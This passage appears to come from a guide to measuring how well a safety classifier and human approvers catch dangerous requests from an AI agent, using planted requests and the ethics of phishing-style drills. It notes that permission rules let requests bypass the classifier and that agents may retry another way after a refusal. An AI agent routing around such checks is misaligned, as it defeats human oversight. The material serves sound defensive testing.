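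If the predicted miss rate of 10.4% is correct, about six of the 60 requests should get through, and the number will fall between 2 and 11 about 97% of the time. Twelve or more would be a reason to doubt the calculation. The test is good at finding large errors. It would almost always produce at least 12 failures if the true miss rate were 30%, but only a little over half the time if the rate were 20%. Six failures would fit the prediction but wouldn't confirm it, because they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

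The test also can't replace measuring the approver separately, because a classifier that blocks 89% of the requests would let only about seven of the 60 reach a person.

The tester should record where each request stopped. The observed results below are invented.

| What happened to the request | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Ran under an existing permission rule, with no further check | 0 | 9 |
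| Classifier blocked it | 53 | 45 |
| Approver stopped it | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Ran after passing both checks | 6 | 5 |

Fourteen requests got through, more than twice the prediction. Permission rules let nine of them through before they reached the classifier. The classifier blocked 88% of the 51 requests that did reach it, and five got past both checks, much as expected. The measured miss rates may be fine, but the prediction was wrong because it was based on every request reaching the classifier. In auto mode, Anthropic sets aside only the broadest permission rules, so the others still take effect before a command reaches the classifier. The company should fix the rules that let those nine requests through, and then repeat the test with new requests.

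Some of the tests should continue after a refusal, because an agent that can't do something one way may try another. If each attempt had an independent 10.4% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would get through 28% of the time. A company that wants to know how many tasks end in harm should count a task as one failure if any attempt gets through, and compare the result with the predicted failure rate for whole tasks.

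## Running tests without harming the people tested

Planted requests and phishing drills deceive the people who receive them, which can do harm even when nothing dangerous can happen. In June 2026 the health authority of Newfoundland and Labrador, in Canada, ran a phishing drill that offered staff and physicians an extra paid day off. Anyone who clicked the button in the email to claim the day failed. The email came while staff were introducing a new software system, according to SC Media's *Canadian healthcare organization apologizes for insensitive phishing test* (2026). The nurses' union said its members already struggled to get paid time off because of burnout and staff shortages. The interim chief executive admitted that the exercise had "missed a mark" and promised a review, which was still unfinished in September, as Fagan reported in *NLHS Still Reviewing Controversial Holiday Phishing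 Exercise* (2026).

Other employers have made the same mistake. *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?* (Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues) describes a drill at Tribune Publishing that promised bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000 after years of layoffs and pay cuts. In October 2026 the New York Knicks apologised for a drill that offered employees championship rings (Udinmwen, *New York Knicks tricked employees with fake email in cyber test*, 2026).

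A badly chosen lure mostly hurts the people who believed it and damages their trust in whoever sent it. Even a covert test with an inoffensive story can embarrass someone in front of colleagues or make staff ignore genuine requests that resemble the test. It can also disrupt operations if someone takes it for a real attack and starts shutting things down.

### How people feel after a drill

In *Simulated Stress* (2024), Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues measured some of these effects at a manufacturing company with more than 16,000 employees. In January 2023 the company sent each employee one of three fake phishing emails without announcing the drill. In total, 4,520 people clicked and 3,034 used a button to report the email. Both groups immediately saw an invitation to a questionnaire, which 309 of the clickers and 99 of the reporters completed.

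| Average answer | Clicked | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stress right now (1–10) | 5.40 | 3.39 |
| Stress on an average working day (1–10) | 5.50 | 4.81 |
| Confidence in dealing with phishing (1–5) | 3.56 | 4.10 |

The clickers were two points more stressed than the reporters, and Schöps and colleagues conclude that the drill increased the clickers' stress. But the clickers were about as stressed as on their average working day, while the reporters were 1.4 points less stressed than on theirs. Much of the gap may therefore come from the reporters feeling pleased that they had reported the email, especially as a pop-up had just congratulated them. When asked directly, clickers did say they felt more stressed than before, but only slightly on average.

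A small average effect can hide severe reactions. One person who clicked wrote that they now felt "worthless within the company". An interviewee in IT, who had access to important systems, described a constant fear that an attack would start with them.

The difference in confidence is harder to interpret because nobody measured confidence before the drill. People who already doubted their ability to spot phishing may have been more likely to click. Still, 18 of the 196 clickers who gave usable written answers described losing confidence. Schöps and colleagues consider this harmful because people who doubt that they can do a security task are less likely to do it. The loss may also correct overconfidence in people who had felt sure they would spot every phishing email.

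About 84% of those who gave usable written answers thought the drill was effective, and all 21 interviewees saw it as positive. More than half of the interviewees wanted drills more often. Lain and colleagues heard similar views in 25 interviews after their six-week experiment, though a minority were annoyed. These were all volunteers talking about their own employer's policy, and only about 7% of the clickers in the manufacturing company answered the questionnaire. The interviews show that many employees can accept covert tests, but volunteers' answers can't be used to estimate how many employees resent them.

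### What a campaign costs

Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues (2023), in *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources*, followed a European company with over 30,000 employees while it chose a supplier of phishing drills and security training. They estimate that the preparations before launch took 1,794.5 working hours and cost €54,245 in staff time, excluding the supplier's fee. That is less than €2 per employee. Much of the work went into comparing suppliers, which a company that runs its own small test could avoid.

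Handling the reports that a drill generates may take a lot of staff time. One company abandoned a campaign because the reports overwhelmed its service desk. In a later trial with about 500 users, its staff had to process roughly 500 mistaken reports a month by hand, and one manager guessed that a full launch to 22,500 people might produce 10,000 a month. At five minutes each, those would take more than 800 hours a month. Organisers should start with a small group and measure the extra work before including everyone.

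In *Analysing Simulated Phishing Campaigns for Staff*, Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm argue that the combined drawbacks of simulated phishing clearly outweigh its benefits. They warn that exempting drill emails from the filter can let real attacks through, and that criminals can pose as the organisers and send staff links to their supposed results. Employees who spot a real phishing email may assume it is a drill and not report it. Others become so cautious that they leave invoices unpaid and job applications unread.

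They also raise legal problems. In Germany an employer has to consult the works council, which represents staff, before covertly assessing employees. Data protection law may prevent the employer from identifying individuals, and copying another company's logo may infringe its trademark. Their deepest objection is about trust. In a drill one group of employees attacks the rest, so staff may feel that the security team is out to catch them, just when the team needs their help.

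Volkamer and colleagues have seen several campaigns stop or shrink because help desks couldn't cope, but they don't measure how often the other harms occur. Some of those harms depend on the method; a planted permission prompt, for example, doesn't need a logo or an exception in the mail filter. The confusion between tests and attacks is harder to avoid, and people who think that every threat is a test have little reason to be careful with the next one. There is some evidence of this confusion. One employee told Lain and colleagues about opening two emails despite being "100% sure" that they were bad. Another, who had fallen for two drills, was confident of never having received a real phishing email at work.

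### Practice and measurement

Matt Linton of Google proposed in 2024 that organisations replace covert phishing tests with announced drills. He compares today's tests to early fire-evacuation tests, some of which surprised people and were more likely to injure them than to help them survive. Survival improved once buildings had wider doors and lit exits, and announced drills eventually replaced the surprise tests. Linton's sample email begins "Hello! I am a Phishing Email", describes what a real one might ask for, and explains how to report it. The security team records how many people complete the exercise and how soon the first report arrives. When Linton wrote this, rules such as those of FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, still required Google to run covert tests every year.

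Like a fire drill, an announced phishing drill lets people practise what to do once they know there is a threat. It can also reveal a broken report button. But real phishing emails come without an alarm, and the hard part is noticing that something is wrong. An announced drill can't show how many people would have recognised the email unprompted.

The main argument for covert tests is that people may perform very differently when they know they are being tested. Radiologists who read planted mammograms missed far fewer of the same cancers in a declared session, though cancers were also more common in that session. Lain and colleagues suggest announced drills, but concede that covert tests would be hard to replace as a metric.

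Although Linton's opponents are largely right about measurement, he is largely right that there is little reason to trick people when the aim is to teach them to report. Drills seem to help mainly by reminding people of the threat, and an announced exercise might do that just as well.

A test meant to estimate a catch rate usually has to be covert, but it doesn't have to be frequent or include everyone. A company could hold announced exercises for all staff several times a year and run one covert test on a random sample. The company can run an announced test of the approval screen first, so that it fixes an unclear display before it deceives anyone.

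People can also consent to a covert test. The radiologists had agreed to receive planted cases without knowing which ones were planted. Schwab and colleagues tested how much consent matters by asking 793 people in the UK to rate a planned phishing drill from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 10 (fully acceptable). Each person read one of 16 versions of the plan.

| Feature of the plan | Change in the rating |
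|---|---|
| Employees consent beforehand | +0.90 |
| The email promises a pay rise | −0.47 |
| People who click have to take training | +0.29 (could be chance) |
| People who click have to attend an interview | −1.64 |
| People who click lose their jobs | −3.37 |

These are reactions to an imaginary company, where nobody loses anything from a false pay rise. The Tribune case suggests the effect can be much larger after real pay cuts.

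Asking for consent could bias the result, because the people who refuse may be the least careful or the most overworked. Where the law allows, an employer can instead give everyone general notice, agree the test with staff representatives, and let people opt out for personal reasons. The report should state how many people opted out. Volkamer and colleagues point out that notice may make people more suspicious, particularly if the campaign is short. Announcing that tests may come at any time in the next year, then waiting a few weeks before the first one, should reduce this effect.

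### How punishment spoils the result

Punishing people for a single failure is unfair to good approvers, who will also miss some tests. An approver who catches 80% of dangerous requests has a 59% chance of missing at least one of four tests, while an approver who catches only 20% will still pass one test in five on average.

Disciplining approvers for misses also changes what the test measures. An approver who fears discipline may start refusing anything slightly unusual, which raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. An alarming memo can have the same effect. A test made up only of dangerous requests would show the higher catch rate but not the extra false alarms, so the change would look like a success.

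Fear also encourages people to hide their mistakes. Volkamer and colleagues warn that employees who realise they have fallen for a real attack may say nothing, which delays the security team's efforts to limit the damage. In a test, frightened approvers have a reason to warn one another, or to claim afterwards that they had guessed it was a test. The catch rate then partly reflects how quickly word of the test spread.

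The evidence on deliberate sabotage is more reassuring. Volkamer and colleagues suggest that some employees click on every link in protest, but the people surveyed by Schwab and colleagues rated their own chance of knowingly clicking at only 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. Neither consent nor the threatened consequences made a significant difference to this rating. People may behave differently when they are angry with a real employer.

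A threat can reduce clicks on phishing emails, as the warning of compulsory training seemed to do in the six-week experiment by Lain and colleagues. But people may have clicked less on all emails, so an employer who uses threats should at least check whether staff still respond to genuine requests.

### Rules for a covert test

Before the first test, a company could send its approvers a notice like this:

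> At some point in the next year, we may show you a fake dangerous request during your normal work. Nothing you approve in a test will run. We are testing the approval process, and your manager will not see your individual result. If a request worries you, refuse it, report it and warn your colleagues, as you would at any other time. We will tell you afterwards which requests were tests.

To keep its promise about results, the company has to report them by group, as the security office in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) did when it gave executives only combined figures. The groups must be large enough to hide individuals, since in a team of three everyone may guess who failed. The analyst still needs to know which results came from the same person, because repeated tests of one approver are not independent. Code numbers can link those results without naming the person,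 provided that someone outside the management line keeps the list of names and deletes it on an agreed date.

An approver who misses test after test may need help, or may be the wrong person to review irreversible actions. The company should agree with staff representatives beforehand on how many test results would justify talking to an approver about this, and who would do it. Required training is a better first response than a disciplinary interview, and it did not make the plan less acceptable to the people surveyed.

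Encouraging people to warn colleagues makes the measurement harder. Tóth and colleagues divided employees into 30 random groups partly to make such warnings less likely, which is reasonable. Telling people to keep quiet is unreasonable, because in a real attack their warnings protect everyone else. Eight of the 21 employees interviewed by Schöps and colleagues thought nobody should discuss a drill while it was running, which is a bad habit for a company to teach. Instead of asking for silence, the tester can record when the first warning went out and analyse later decisions separately.

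A useful rule for test pretexts is to bar any that would leave people who believed them feeling worse off when they learned the truth. This rules out false bonuses, days off, layoffs, medical results and family emergencies, but usually permits a request to check a login. Someone who knows the recipients' current troubles should also read each pretext before it goes out, because one that is otherwise acceptable could upset them.

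The suppliers that Brunken and colleagues observed objected that real attackers would not hold back. The project team mostly agreed, but under pressure from other departments it dropped lures that promised bonuses or imitated new data protection policies. The objection is partly right, because the barred lures may be among the most effective, and a test without them can overstate the catch rate. But an employer can assume that some staff will fall for a fake bonus, rather than hurt them with a test to confirm it, and make sure that a single click or approval can't do much damage.

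**Technical safeguards.** A company that tries out every planted request in advance can promise that nothing will run. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), the fake login pages stored nothing that employees typed and redirected the employees to the real website. Testers should avoid asking people to switch off a security tool, since someone might do it. When the test ends, testers should remove any exemption from the mail filter before an attacker finds it.

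**Each test needs a contact who can stop it.** This person needs a list of all the test requests, the authority to cancel any that haven't been sent, and a phone number that the help desk and security team have. During their 15-month study, Lain and colleagues had to cancel a fake message from the chief executive because it caused confusion inside the company. The contact also has to distinguish tests from real attacks quickly, because an attack could arrive on the same day as a test.

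**Debriefing.** People who catch a test may need to hear about it sooner than people who miss it. A developer who refuses to send a secret key to an unknown server may sensibly replace every key and halt the next release. The tester should step in within minutes, thank the developer and explain. Someone who noticed nothing can be told a few days later, once the team has finished, to avoid affecting the results. Anyone who becomes worried should get an immediate explanation. Volkamer and colleagues favour discussing results in meetings, where staff can ask questions. Those meetings should cover what the company will change, without naming anyone.

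**Review.** Someone independent of the test team should decide whether the result is worth the deception, and staff representatives should see the plan early enough to change it. Schöps and colleagues had no university ethics board, so they took their study to the company's works council and to its data protection teams in each country. This doesn't have to take long. In the case Brunken and colleagues followed, the works council, data protection staff and lawyers together accounted for 22 of the 1,794.5 hours. In Newfoundland, a nurse who read the email beforehand could probably have explained what was wrong with it.
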